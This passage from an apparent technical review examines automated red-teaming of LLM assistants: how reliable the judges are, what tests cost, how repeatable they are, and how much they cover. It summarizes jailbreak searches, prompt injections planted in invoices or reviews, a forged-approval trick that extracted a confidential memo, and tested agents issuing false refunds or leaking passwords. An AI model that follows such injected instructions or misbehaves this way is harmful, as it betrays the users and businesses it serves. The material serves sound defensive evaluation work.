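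Superficial features of a reply can also make judges miss failures. Gao added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful replies that chat models, acting as judges, had correctly flagged. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The added sentence almost never changed the HarmBench classifier's verdict, but a gradient-based search using the classifier's internal workings fooled it in 21 of 30 cases.

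If the shop's attacking program gets its scores from a model that reads the transcript, it might learn to make the assistant repeat "your refund has been approved" without issuing a refund. A check of the database would show that no refund was issued. Where no such check is possible, the tester can use one judge to guide the search and another for the final score, then read some of the transcripts marked as successes. In *ATTCK-R*, the same judge does both jobs. Owiredu-Ashley avoids the problem by showing the attacker the target's replies but not the scores, though this also deprives it of useful guidance. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

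### Panels and checklists

In *ADVERSA*, three models score each reply from 1 to 5, and a reply counts as a failure if at least two of them give it 4 or more. Combining judges in this way helps if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, judges that were right on just over half of all replies were right on at most 30% of those that every other judge had misjudged. In tests by Erez and colleagues, a majority vote of three models matched their verifier on 88.1% of replies, slightly less than the 89.3% for the best model alone.

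High agreement can also be an effect of the mix of replies. Khandelwal (2026), in *ADVERSABENCH*, ran 45 tests on a deliberately weak model and found that pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time. Nearly every verdict was a failure, though, so the judges would have agreed about as often by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

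One pair agreed 86.7% of the time, no better than the 87.3% expected by chance (kappa of about −0.05). The panel split on none of the 15 reasoning tests but on five of the 15 instruction-following tests, so a person with limited time should start with those five.

Checklists address a different problem, that judges may define failure differently. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses three models from different families. One breaks the reply into separate claims and fills in a checklist, another challenges the checklist answers, and a third defends them. The key items cover whether harmful instructions are complete, contain real values instead of placeholders, and are specific enough to act on. Across 42 pairings of a model with a harmful goal, the attack success rate was 97.6% to 100% if one key item was enough, but 66.7% to 78.6% if the reply had to meet them all. Both measures are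 legitimate, but they describe different degrees of harm, which a single overall score would hide.

The shop's checklist could have separate items for issuing a forbidden refund, promising one, and misstating the policy. A developer would then know what to fix, and two judges who disagreed could see on which item.

### Failures that no single reply shows

Suppose a customer returns a faulty pair of headphones that cost $120. The assistant refunds $70 for the fault and, ten messages later, $60 for late delivery. Either refund might be reasonable, but together they exceed the price paid. The judges in *ADVERSA* would miss this kind of failure because they are given only the current reply, but a program that adds up the refunds would catch it.

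Harm can also build up gradually in the text. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user spreads a harmful objective over several turns. All three target models produced much more harmful content this way than when they received the whole objective in one message. A judge that scores each turn separately may find nothing seriously wrong with any of them.

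Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. They reviewed 100 simulated conversations, most five to nine turns long, and found 23 distinct defects. The automated check had flagged none. In one type of conversation, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the assistant to confirm the order. To tell whether the assistant confirms the right thing, the judge has to compare the final action with a proposal from several messages earlier.

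Despite the zero, the judging model wrote notes about suspected faults in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. It filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice, because its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. The rubric didn't affect the pass-or-fail result, since a conversation failed only if the assistant stopped working or broke one of a few fixed rules.

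The correction formula can't recover the true rate from an observed rate of zero, because the numerator is then specificity − 1, which is zero or negative however many failures the judge has missed. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge the contents of the cart before and after each turn, adding the missing categories to the rubric, and making the result depend on them. They have not yet tested these changes.

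For the refund assistant, a program could check the total paid out. A model could read the whole transcript alongside the refund log to look for broken promises and contradictory statements about the return window. The shop should also have someone read a random sample of the conversations that both judges passed, since any missed failures would be among them.

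## Cost and repeatability

Paying someone to read a sample of conversations usually costs far more than generating them all. Quoted prices for red-teaming often cover the model calls but not the work before and after them.

### Set-up, running and review

Set-up costs for testing the refund assistant include writing the 300 requests, deciding the correct outcome of each, and building a copy of the order system. An attacker that needs training costs more to set up. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) presents a prompt-injection attacker that cost about $20 in model fees to train, plus a subscription to a coding assistant. The attacker then makes up to 10 attempts per test case. The paper estimates that an attacker trained with reinforcement learning may need 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost over $100 on a model such as GPT-5, and that it often works poorly on other targets. *AgenticRed*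 (2026) automates the design of the attack system. One search for a design takes five days and costs $500 to $1,000, nearly all for processor time.

The cost of skilled labour is harder to estimate. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent from their company, Dreadnode, that turns a plain-English objective into a set of attacks. It ran 7,727 trials against the model Llama Scout in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. They say this work used to take weeks, but they didn't time experts doing it by hand. They expect a full assessment to take days.

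The expense of human review recurs with every run. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) conclude from their experience of building an automated security-testing platform that this review dominates the cost of a scan once cheap models do the routine work. Reviewers spend much of their time on false alarms. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and a string-matching judge flags 330, of which only 45 are real. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 11 hours. A second judge that makes different mistakes would cut the 330 to about 67, but would lose seven of the real failures.

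### Counting queries

The number of queries to the target is the most common measure of running cost, because it doesn't depend on anyone's prices. A fixed scan needs one query per prompt, or five if the tester collects five replies to each. The number of queries varies greatly between adaptive attacks.

| Method | Queries to the target for each goal |
|---|---|
| Fixed scan | 1 per prompt |
| PAIR | About 20 |
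| REPRO | Median 24, mean 161, maximum 5,589 |
| Random search guided by word probabilities | Up to 10,000 |
| GCG | About 256,000 |

GCG, a gradient-based search from 2023, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each. The attacker runs the model, so the queries use processor time instead of incurring fees. GCG is at the high end of the range for resources used and isn't a guide to what attacks need today.

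*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested an evolutionary attack, also called REPRO, on 36 models. The attack starts with 24 prompts, keeps the best three, and adds 21 new ones in each later round. The median of 24 queries therefore means that the first batch succeeded on more than half of the goals, before the search had adapted to any reply. On those goals, REPRO worked like a small fixed scan. But up to eight of the 24 prompts could come from attacks that had worked on earlier goals, so a tester with no earlier successes to reuse might need more queries.

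The median is also a poor basis for a budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed kept query counts for 211 goals, which took a mean of 161 queries each, or about 34,000 in total. Multiplying the median by 211 gives only about 5,000, mostly because a few goals took far more queries than the rest. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that REPRO's median is about 417 times more efficient than the random search, but this compares REPRO's typical case with the random search's upper limit. REPRO's worst case took more than half as many queries as that limit.

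REPRO's 100% success rate on every model also depends on how long the search may run. The search stops when its own judge accepts an attack or when it runs out of restarts or rounds. In a separate test limited to 100 rounds, it succeeded on 98% of goals against Llama-3.3-70B. The query counts exclude the model that rewrites the prompts, which ran on the researchers' own hardware.

### What a conversation costs

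Model providers charge by the token, with one rate for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. In a conversation, most of the tokens are ones the model has already read, because the program sends the whole history again at every turn. If the standing instructions take S tokens and each turn adds m, then over T turns a model reads

input tokens = T × S + m × T(T + 1) / 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the length of a conversation can more than double its price.

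Published costs range from a fraction of a cent to about 20 cents per conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses a simulated user in the same way, though it doesn't study attacks. Its 228 five-turn conversations cost $15 to $46 for each model tested, or 7 to 20 cents per conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user and accounted for 67% of the spending. The judge accounted for only 4%, because it read each conversation once. The multi-turn attacks by Shen and colleagues cost 6.7 cents each before judging. A cheaper attacker model accounted for 31% of that, and the targets accounted for the rest. In Petri, the auditor typically uses the most tokens, and the turn limit is one of the two main ways to control cost, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*.

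The shop can work out its budget from current prices. *E2SIM* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Suppose the shop uses that model for every role, and the assistant and the simulated customer each have 3,000 tokens of instructions. Each writes 300 tokens a turn, but 150 of those are reasoning that the other never sees, so together they add 300 tokens a turn to the conversation.

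Over ten turns, the two models each read 46,500 tokens and write 3,000, at a combined cost of 2.6 cents. A judge that reads 7,000 tokens and writes 500 adds 0.2 cents, for a total of 2.8 cents. At Petri's default limit of 30 turns, the total would be 11.7 cents, more than four times as much for three times the length. Luna's price for text it has recently read and stored is a tenth of the usual rate, and this discount would reduce the cost of the ten-turn conversation to about 1.4 cents.

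The table uses the undiscounted price and assumes that the shop's testers cost $60 an hour. The cost of the adaptive attack includes a rewriting model and a scoring model as well as the assistant.

| | Fixed scan | Adaptive attack | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 300 requests | 20 goals, 200 queries each | 300 ten-turn conversations |
| Model cost per query or conversation | 0.1 cents | 0.33 cents | 2.8 cents |
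| Total model cost | $0.31 | $13 | $8 |
| Set-up | 20 hours, $1,200 | 15 hours, $900 | 30 hours, $1,800 |
| Review | 1.5 hours, $90 | 3 hours, $180 | 10 hours, $600 |
| First run | About $1,290 | About $1,093 | About $2,408 |
| Each later run | About $90 | About $193 | About $608 |

The hours are guesses, and a shop that already had a test copy of its order system would need fewer. But the conclusion would hold even if they were far off, because model fees make up little more than 1% of the cost of any first run. Even with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the customer, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the 300 conversations would cost about $97, less than a sixth of the cost of the review. A cheaper attacker model would not be worth the savings if it found fewer failures.

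Model fees make up a larger share of the cost in very large tests, because they grow with the total number of conversations, while review costs grow only with the number that people read. Longer conversations and more expensive target models also raise the fees.

### From attempts to distinct failures

The price of an attempt is a poor guide to the cost of finding a failure. *DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) reports an experiment much like the running example, run by Humanbound, a company that develops a red-teaming tool. The target was a support bot that could look up orders and issue refunds. Two attacker models took turns playing the customer, in two runs of 97 conversations each. Humanbound counted a failure whenever the log contained a refund for an order that didn't exist.

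GPT-6 Luna obtained 7 false refunds in one run and 10 in the other, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash obtained 41 and 50. Every conversation cost between 0.25 and 0.36 cents, whichever model attacked, so a false refund cost between 2 and 5 cents with Luna and less than 1 cent with DeepSeek.

All of those refunds broke the same rule, though. If one repair, such as checking that the order exists, would have prevented all 50, the run found one fault for about 30 cents. The other 49 refunds show how easy the fault is to exploit, but they don't give the developers anything else to fix.

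To count distinct failures, a tester needs a rule for deciding when two are the same. Grouping them by the repair they need is the most useful for developers, but someone has to diagnose each one. Grouping them by the attacker's goal is easy to automate. Dheekonda and colleagues recorded 401 full jailbreaks, one for every 19 trials. They tested only 68 goals, so grouping by goal gives at most 68 distinct failures, with an average of at least 114 trials for each.

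Repeated runs find fewer and fewer new failures. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) measured this for models that search software for memory errors, a task with the same economics. An audit by a closed model cost about $10, or $0.67 for each defect that wasn't already public, which implies about 15 such defects per audit. Three audits together found only 26 different ones because many of the later finds were repeats, so the cost per distinct defect rose to about $1.15.

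The judge's standard also affects the cost of each successful attack. Shen and colleagues spent $2.80 on 42 attacks, which works out to about 7 cents per success at the 97.6% success rate they reported under their looser criterion, and 10 cents at the 66.7% they reported under the strictest one.

### Same inputs, same procedure, same conclusion

"Repeatable" can mean that a tester can replay identical inputs, rerun the same procedure, or reach the same conclusion. A test may be repeatable in one of these senses but not the others.

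A fixed scan lets the shop, or anyone with its file of requests, replay the same inputs, though the number of failures may still vary slightly between runs. If the shop also saves the replies, an outsider can check the judge's verdicts without running the assistant.

With a simulated user, the shop can rerun the procedure but will almost never get the same conversation. Noumi and colleagues give a bound on how often two runs match. A run consists of many sampled choices, such as which argument the customer tries or which tool the assistant calls, and two runs are identical only if every choice is. If there are L choices and each recurs with probability at most k, then

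P(identical runs) ≤ kᴸ

With k = 0.99 and L = 200, the bound is about 13%. A k of 0.99 already describes a nearly fixed choice, since a model that picks one of two options 99.5% of the time makes the same choice in about 99% of pairs of runs (0.995² + 0.005²). If it picks one option 90% of the time, two runs match only 82% of the time, and 20 such choices lower the bound to 2%. An early difference also affects everything after it, because each model replies to what the other just wrote.

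Noumi and colleagues recommend removing choices rather than lowering the model's randomness setting, and argue that the number of choices matters far more. In the formula, the two remedies are about equally effective, since 20 choices at k = 0.99 and 200 choices at k = 0.999 both give 82%. Removing choices may still be easier in practice, because the shop can write the customer's name, order and opening message in advance and limit the number of turns.

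Two of Noumi and colleagues' customers complained that scanning unchanged code twice had produced different numbers of findings. The researchers suggest comparing the findings themselves. If A and B are the sets of distinct failures from two runs, their agreement is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

the number of failures found in both runs divided by the number found in either. If one run on the refund assistant finds eight faults and another finds seven, with five in common, the agreement is 5/10, or 50%. The software audits did no better than this. In the best conditions, all three audits found between a quarter and a half of the defects that any of them found, and in the worst they had none in common.

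Average scores stabilise after fewer runs than lists of faults do. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran simulated conversations in eight Norwegian scenarios and scored each model from 0 to 100. For models with normal safety training, a single run typically differed from the average of ten by 8.3 points, and the average of nine runs differed by 0.9. The 0.9 figure understates the uncertainty because those nine runs were among the ten. If runs vary independently, a one-run gap of 8.3 points means a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points away from the average of a very large number of runs. A shop therefore has little basis for choosing an assistant that scores 73 over one that scores 71.

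### Replaying a recorded conversation

A simulated conversation won't repeat itself exactly, so a shop might save one that led to a forbidden refund and replay the customer's messages to the next version of its assistant. This turns the conversation into a fixed scan, but the messages may no longer make sense. For example, the old assistant may have offered to ask a supervisor, and the customer replied, "Then please ask her now." That reply makes no sense if the new assistant has refused the refund and offered a repair instead. The new assistant might pass the test because the customer seems confused, even though it would have given the refund to a customer who responded to the repair offer.

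The shop could instead show the new assistant the entire recorded history, including the old assistant's replies, and ask only for the next message. The text is then coherent and the test is exactly repeatable, but it measures how the new assistant continues a conversation it might never have got into. This works for checking one known failure. Testing the whole assistant requires a customer who can respond to what it says.

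### When a model changes

A test can also stop being repeatable when someone else changes or withdraws a component it relies on. Midway through Noumi and colleagues' project, the model that wrote their attacks began refusing tasks it had completed the week before. Their code was the same, but the provider had changed its safety classifier. In mid-2026, a provider suspended worldwide access to one frontier model after a government order on export controls, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. Any test that relied on that model had to wait or use a different one.

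They advise testers to choose dated versions of models, where providers offer them, over names that always point to the latest version. They also run a short set of standard checks before each round of testing. For the shop, testers could ask the attacker model to write ten familiar refund arguments, to catch any refusals before the test begins.

A bot's measured failure rate can depend heavily on the attacker. In Humanbound's experiment, the same bot had a failure rate of about 9% against Luna and 47% against DeepSeek over the two runs. Luna often undermined its own attacks, for instance by telling the bot not to issue a refund unless it had confirmed the details. In Luna's first run, 57 of its 776 messages had a final paragraph that began with a phrase such as "I can't". DeepSeek's two runs used different hosting companies, which might have contributed to the difference between their results,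 41 and 50, although chance alone could easily produce that gap.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows about the target. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports tests in which Petri's auditor received extra material about the target. A codebase sometimes reduced the amount of misbehaviour the auditor drew out, and transcripts of the target's past behaviour brought no convincing benefit.

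Gautam and colleagues tested many combinations of target, auditor and judge to compare how much each influenced the results. They measured this with partial eta-squared, the share of the variation that one factor explains after setting aside what the others explain. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. When they added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the auditor's figure rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18.

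Many disagreements between reliable judges were about the overall level of the scores. A judge that scores every target five points lower doesn't change the difference between two targets. Changing the auditor did change the differences, because a different auditor asks different questions. For a shop comparing two versions of its assistant, changing the simulated customer is therefore riskier than changing the judge.

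### When nothing fails

Repetition also determines how much a clean result is worth. If n attempts are independent, setting the chance of no failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. After 30, the number of attempts in the steered test of refunds on other customers' orders, it could be as high as 9.5%. After 1,000, the upper limit is about 0.3%. When the number of attempts is large, 3 divided by that number gives nearly the same limit.

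The limit applies only to attempts produced in the same way, and only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half, the limit for rare failures roughly doubles. Attempts within one adaptive search also aren't independent, since each builds on the last. If five searches of 200 queries each find nothing, the 1,000 queries count as only five independent trials. The shop can then conclude with 95% confidence only that such a search would succeed less than 45% of the time.

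### What to record

Gautam and colleagues treat a score as valid only for one combination of scenarios, rubric, auditor, judge, sampling settings and number of reruns. Changing any of these, in their view, creates a new instrument. For someone else to repeat the shop's test, the shop's report would need to include at least the following.

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Target | Dated model version, instructions, policy, tools, settings and hosting company |
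| Attacker | Model version, instructions, knowledge of the target, and any attacks saved from earlier tests |
| Inputs | Exact requests for a scan, or the personas, goals and situations for a simulation |
| Judge | Model or program version, rubric, threshold for a failure, and known error rates |
| Budget | Limits on turns and queries, rule for stopping, use of rollback, and number of reruns |
| Results | Attempts and failures in each area, range of uncertainty, and full transcripts |

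The test record should include saved attacks because later tests can start from them. REPRO carries successful attacks and strategies from one target to the next, so its results on the 36 models depend partly on the order in which Alotaibi and Ahmed tested them.

The report should also explain how the tester combined repeated runs. Petri averages their scores by default but can report the maximum instead. If five runs of a scenario score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 for bad behaviour, the average is 2.6 and the maximum is 9. Meridian Labs advises checking for audits in which the auditor failed, and dropping or rerunning them. The tester should report how many it dropped.

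Attempts that the judge couldn't assess need their own category. Noumi and colleagues found that red-teaming tools routinely record an error or a blocked reply as a failed attack. They expect this to hide serious model failures in particular, because a provider's filter is more likely to cut off a reply when the attack is working.

Finally, the report has to define its success rate. Dheekonda and colleagues report an 85% success rate, but their breakdown lists only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and another 20 as partial ones. The 85% matches the 573 attacks counted as "findings" in their results, which suggests that it includes 152 attacks that the target refused.

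## Coverage: what each tier finds and misses

A test's coverage is the share of the assistant's possible failures that the test reaches. A shop won't know this share even if it records every detail of its test. A test can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another.

A test covers certain risk categories, or kinds of failure, such as a late refund or a leaked address. It also covers certain attack styles, such as claiming that a manager has already agreed, and certain conversation lengths. Finally, it covers certain application surfaces, the places where outside text can reach the model. The refund assistant takes in text through the chat window, its obvious surface, but also reads order records, including delivery notes where customers can type anything. All 300 requests in the shop's fixed scan go through the chat window.

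### Why nobody knows the totals

People write the list of risk categories, and the results don't show when one is missing. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automation searches such a list better than people do but can't detect what the list leaves out. Gaikwad compares this to cryptography, where researchers spent years testing the mathematics of encryption. A 1993 survey of cash machine fraud then found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics, and that criminals had exploited faulty implementations and careless procedures.

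Attack styles have no known total because people keep inventing them, which is why AutoRedTeamer searches recent papers for new ones.

Conversations can be any length, and a result at one length may not hold at another. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri audits to compare ways of filtering training data. In audits of up to 30 turns, a model trained on data filtered by the paper's method scored 2.91 for concerning behaviour, against 2.95 for one trained on unfiltered data (lower is better). With a limit of 10 turns, the order reversed. The differences are tiny, and the paper claims no advantage over unfiltered data, but testing at only one length would have missed the reversal.

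Application surfaces come closest to being countable, since a developer can list every tool and data source the model uses, but there are too many combinations to test them all. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious instructions in the data sources of test agents, so the number to find was known. Its auditing program found 19% of the compromised sources when it started from general questions and 48% when it started from a separate question for each source, such as a request to check recent unread emails. The program also temporarily blocks each path it finds, because an unconstrained attacker tends to keep rediscovering the same ones. Results depended heavily on the model behind the agent, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the program found roughly 75% to 92% of the sources.

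### The same patients, with and without adaptation

*The Slow Drift of Support* (January 2026) isolates the effect of adapting to the target by using the same simulated patients in a fixed and an adaptive version of the test. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles, each with a psychological condition, a 20-turn escalation plan, and a description of what would count as a breach by the chatbot. Breaches included promising that nothing could go wrong, acting as a therapist and encouraging dependence. The patients talked to three chatbots for up to 20 turns, either following the plan or steered by an adaptive planner.

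| Target | Breaches, planned | Breaches, adaptive | Average turn of first breach, planned | Average turn of first breach, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 88% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

Adapting hardly changed how often a breach occurred. Each version had 150 conversations, and the number with a breach differed by one. But adapting made the first breach come about four and a half turns earlier. The planned version separated the chatbots more clearly, with 20 points between the best and the worst.

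Some of the difference in timing comes from the plans. In one profile, the patient spends the first six turns building rapport through small talk, so an early breach was unlikely even with a weak chatbot. A company that cut such a script to five turns to save money would probably see few failures and might wrongly conclude that its assistant was safe.

*The Slow Drift of Support* reports that, for a given type of patient, adaptive pressure tended to produce one dominant kind of failure, while the planned conversations produced a wider mix. For patients with substance-use problems, for example, the rate of encouraging dependence rose to 100% under adaptive pressure. The narrowing doesn't appear when all patients are pooled. The most common failure, false certainty, made up 56.5% of breaches in the planned conversations and 48.5% in the adaptive ones. The planner probably kept pressing on the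 first weakness it found, which differed between patient types.

Every conversation stopped at the first breach, so the study can't show what either version would have found in the remaining turns. GPT-5.2 played the patient, the planner and the judge, with one agent acting as both planner and judge. Because that agent chose where to press and decided what counted as a breach, breaches could have come earlier without the replies being any worse. The researchers reviewed conversations from 20 of the patients by hand to confirm that the recorded breaches met the criteria, which would catch false alarms but not missed breaches.

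### Four services on the same applications

Most comparisons use one attacker to rank several models, but *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares four red-teaming services: PyRIT, Dreadnode, Promptfoo and DeepTeam. Its 46 scenarios are set in ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and an online shop. Each scenario has a policy, a forbidden outcome and a program that checks the application's records for that outcome. Every service attacked every scenario three times, making 552 runs. A service could send an agent up to ten direct messages, but it had only one try when it had to hide the attack in something the agent would read, such as a product review.

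| Service | Successful runs, of 138 | Scenarios broken, of 46 | Average time per run | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 119.8 seconds | 12,070 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 67.8 seconds | 18,400 (estimated) |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 | 132.5 seconds | 18,790 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 | 122.9 seconds | 19,400 |

Together, the four services broke 18 scenarios, just three more than PyRIT or Dreadnode alone, and all four broke the same 12. Adding services therefore gained little coverage, possibly because all of them used GPT models to write their attacks. Dreadnode's speed advantage comes largely from a single application, where its runs averaged 24 seconds and the others' took 9 to 12 minutes. Tokens were cheap throughout. At GPT-4.1 mini's prices, an average PyRIT run would cost between half a cent and two cents.

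Seven of the 12 shared scenarios failed in every run. At the other extreme, there were four scenarios in which only one service succeeded, and only in a single run. These single successes are weak evidence that the services have different strengths. If every service had the same 1-in-12 chance of success in each run, we would expect one success in 12 runs, and it would necessarily come from a single service.

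Three runs can also miss a real weakness. In its three counted runs, Promptfoo never extracted a confidential memo from a private agent at a simulated company. In a case study of the same scenario, it succeeded after claiming that a project lead had approved the request on Slack. The case study may have used a different attacker model.

The overlap between two tools might seem to offer a way of estimating how many faults exist. Ecologists do this with animals, by marking the ones they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, the estimated total is

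N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

PyRIT and Dreadnode each broke 15 scenarios, 13 of them the same, so the estimated total number of breakable scenarios is 15 × 15 / 13, or about 17. The real number is at least 18, because Promptfoo broke one that both had missed. The formula assumes that the two tools miss scenarios independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the estimate can be too low and make their coverage look nearly complete when it isn't.

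No service broke any of the 14 scenarios in three of the applications: a banking assistant, a smart home, and an agent that manages servers. In 13 of the 14, the attack had to arrive in planted content such as an invoice or a web page, so the services had only one try and couldn't adapt. One banking run nearly succeeded. The agent read a doctored invoice, selected the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm. The test had no user to answer, so the run counted as unsuccessful. A simulated customer who said yes would have shown whether the payment went through.

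The agents under attack ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, small models from 2025, so the success rates may not apply to stronger ones.

### Starting again or continuing the conversation

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, July 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests what an attacker gains from remembering its earlier attempts. An attacker model gets up to 15 rounds to make an agent break a rule. The agent starts each round afresh, but the attacker remembers all the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 21 scenarios, with five contests for every combination of attacker, agent and scenario, or 945 in all.

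After one round, the attackers had beaten Opus and GPT-5.4 in none of the contests and Gemini in 1.0%. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. Extra tries alone probably don't explain the increase. In a smaller experiment with the same limit of 15 tries, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the agent's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that couldn't see them won none.

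Another experiment comes close to comparing an adaptive attack with a simulated user, which has to continue the same conversation after a mistake. When the agent also remembered the earlier rounds, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 to 17. With instructions written for a continuing conversation, the attacker won only 8. A simulated user may therefore miss failures that an attacker could reach by starting again, which any of the shop's customers can do by opening a new chat.

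The overall rates also hide opposite weaknesses. The table shows how often attackers succeeded in two scenarios that Jain and colleagues repeated with larger samples.

| Scenario | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a previous user's password | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Accepts a research paper because of forged authority | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Anyone choosing between Opus and Gemini would need to know which of these failures mattered more. The larger samples were necessary because five contests are too few to establish a rate. Most of the other differences between scenarios are still based on the original small samples.

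Testing too few scenarios can also mislead developers about how well a fix works. The researchers added a paragraph telling the agents to distrust later text that contradicts earlier information. Successful attacks with forged authority fell from 13 of 45 to none, but password leaks stayed at 18 of 45.

Pooling the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone. But the pool ran three times as many contests, and two inputs counted as distinct if their wording differed at all. The gain in scenarios was smaller. Opus beat at least one agent in 13 of the 21 scenarios, and the other two attackers added only two more. In one of those two, Opus failed in all 15 of its contests but won 10 of 45 in a later experiment, so the apparent gap in its coverage was at least partly due to too few tries.

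Coverage also depends on the judge. In a scenario about confidential vendor assessments, the main check recorded no failures in 45 contests, while a broader search of the replies for protected text recorded 24. Some replies flagged by such searches only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

### Whether one tier predicts another

If good results on a fixed scan reliably meant good results with simulated users, the shop could run the cheaper test and skip the other. The best evidence comes from training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, set AI agents to work on reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models. The agents devised training methods and tried to improve results on three to five fixed benchmarks at once. For each benchmark b, their score was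 the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which counted as zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

The best methods also improved the models' behaviour in Petri audits of one, three and five turns, for almost all of the ten failures. Success on several fixed tests therefore carried over to simulated conversations, but success on a single test didn't carry over even to similar fixed tests. Agents that worked on one prompt-injection benchmark achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and their best methods made almost no difference, on average, to results on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

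Beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores also stopped predicting better audit results. Chen and colleagues ranked methods for reducing deception by their benchmark results and audited four of them. The audit score, where lower is better, fell from 8.1 for a method at the bottom to 5.4 for one in the middle, but the top method scored 5.7. A large improvement on several fixed tests may therefore indicate some improvement in conversations too, but choosing between two assistants that both score well requires a separate test. The researchers treat this pattern as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The audits also looked for the same kinds of failure as the benchmarks, so they can't show whether fixed tests predict other kinds.

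Individual attacks often fail when reused against a different model. Jain and colleagues recorded the attackers' messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The messages worked in 67.2% of trials against the original model, but in only 11.8% against the other two. If the shop built its fixed scan from attacks that had worked on its assistant and then switched to another model, it would need to search for new attacks, because a low failure rate on the old scan would mainly show that the new model has different weaknesses.

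### What people still find

On tasks with a clear goal, automation often does better than people working by hand. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles, such as getting a guarded model to reveal protected information. Those who used automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who didn't. Skill and persistence probably account for some of the gap, because people chose whether to automate, and the researchers initially labelled any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated. On some puzzles that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were faster.

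However, someone had already defined the goal of every puzzle. People's clearest advantage is in deciding what to look for. For example, a small test by Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English, then in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A classifier marked none of the English replies as unsafe, but it marked 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%). These numbers are rough, since the 375 prompts are translations of the same 75 requests and no native speakers checked the labels. Software translated the prompts and judged the replies, but a person had to think of testing in languages such as Yoruba.

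People can also try attacks that a model refuses to write. Jain and colleagues give this as a reason to keep human testers. Zhou and colleagues chose GPT models as their attackers partly because some newer models might refuse the task.

People still find successful attacks in red-teaming contests. In the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. This doesn't show that a program would have missed those attacks. Nasr and colleagues explain that people and programs are hard to compare because contestants range from experts to beginners and each attempt takes a person far more effort than it takes a program.

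AI companies evidently still see value in red-teaming contests. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored one with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

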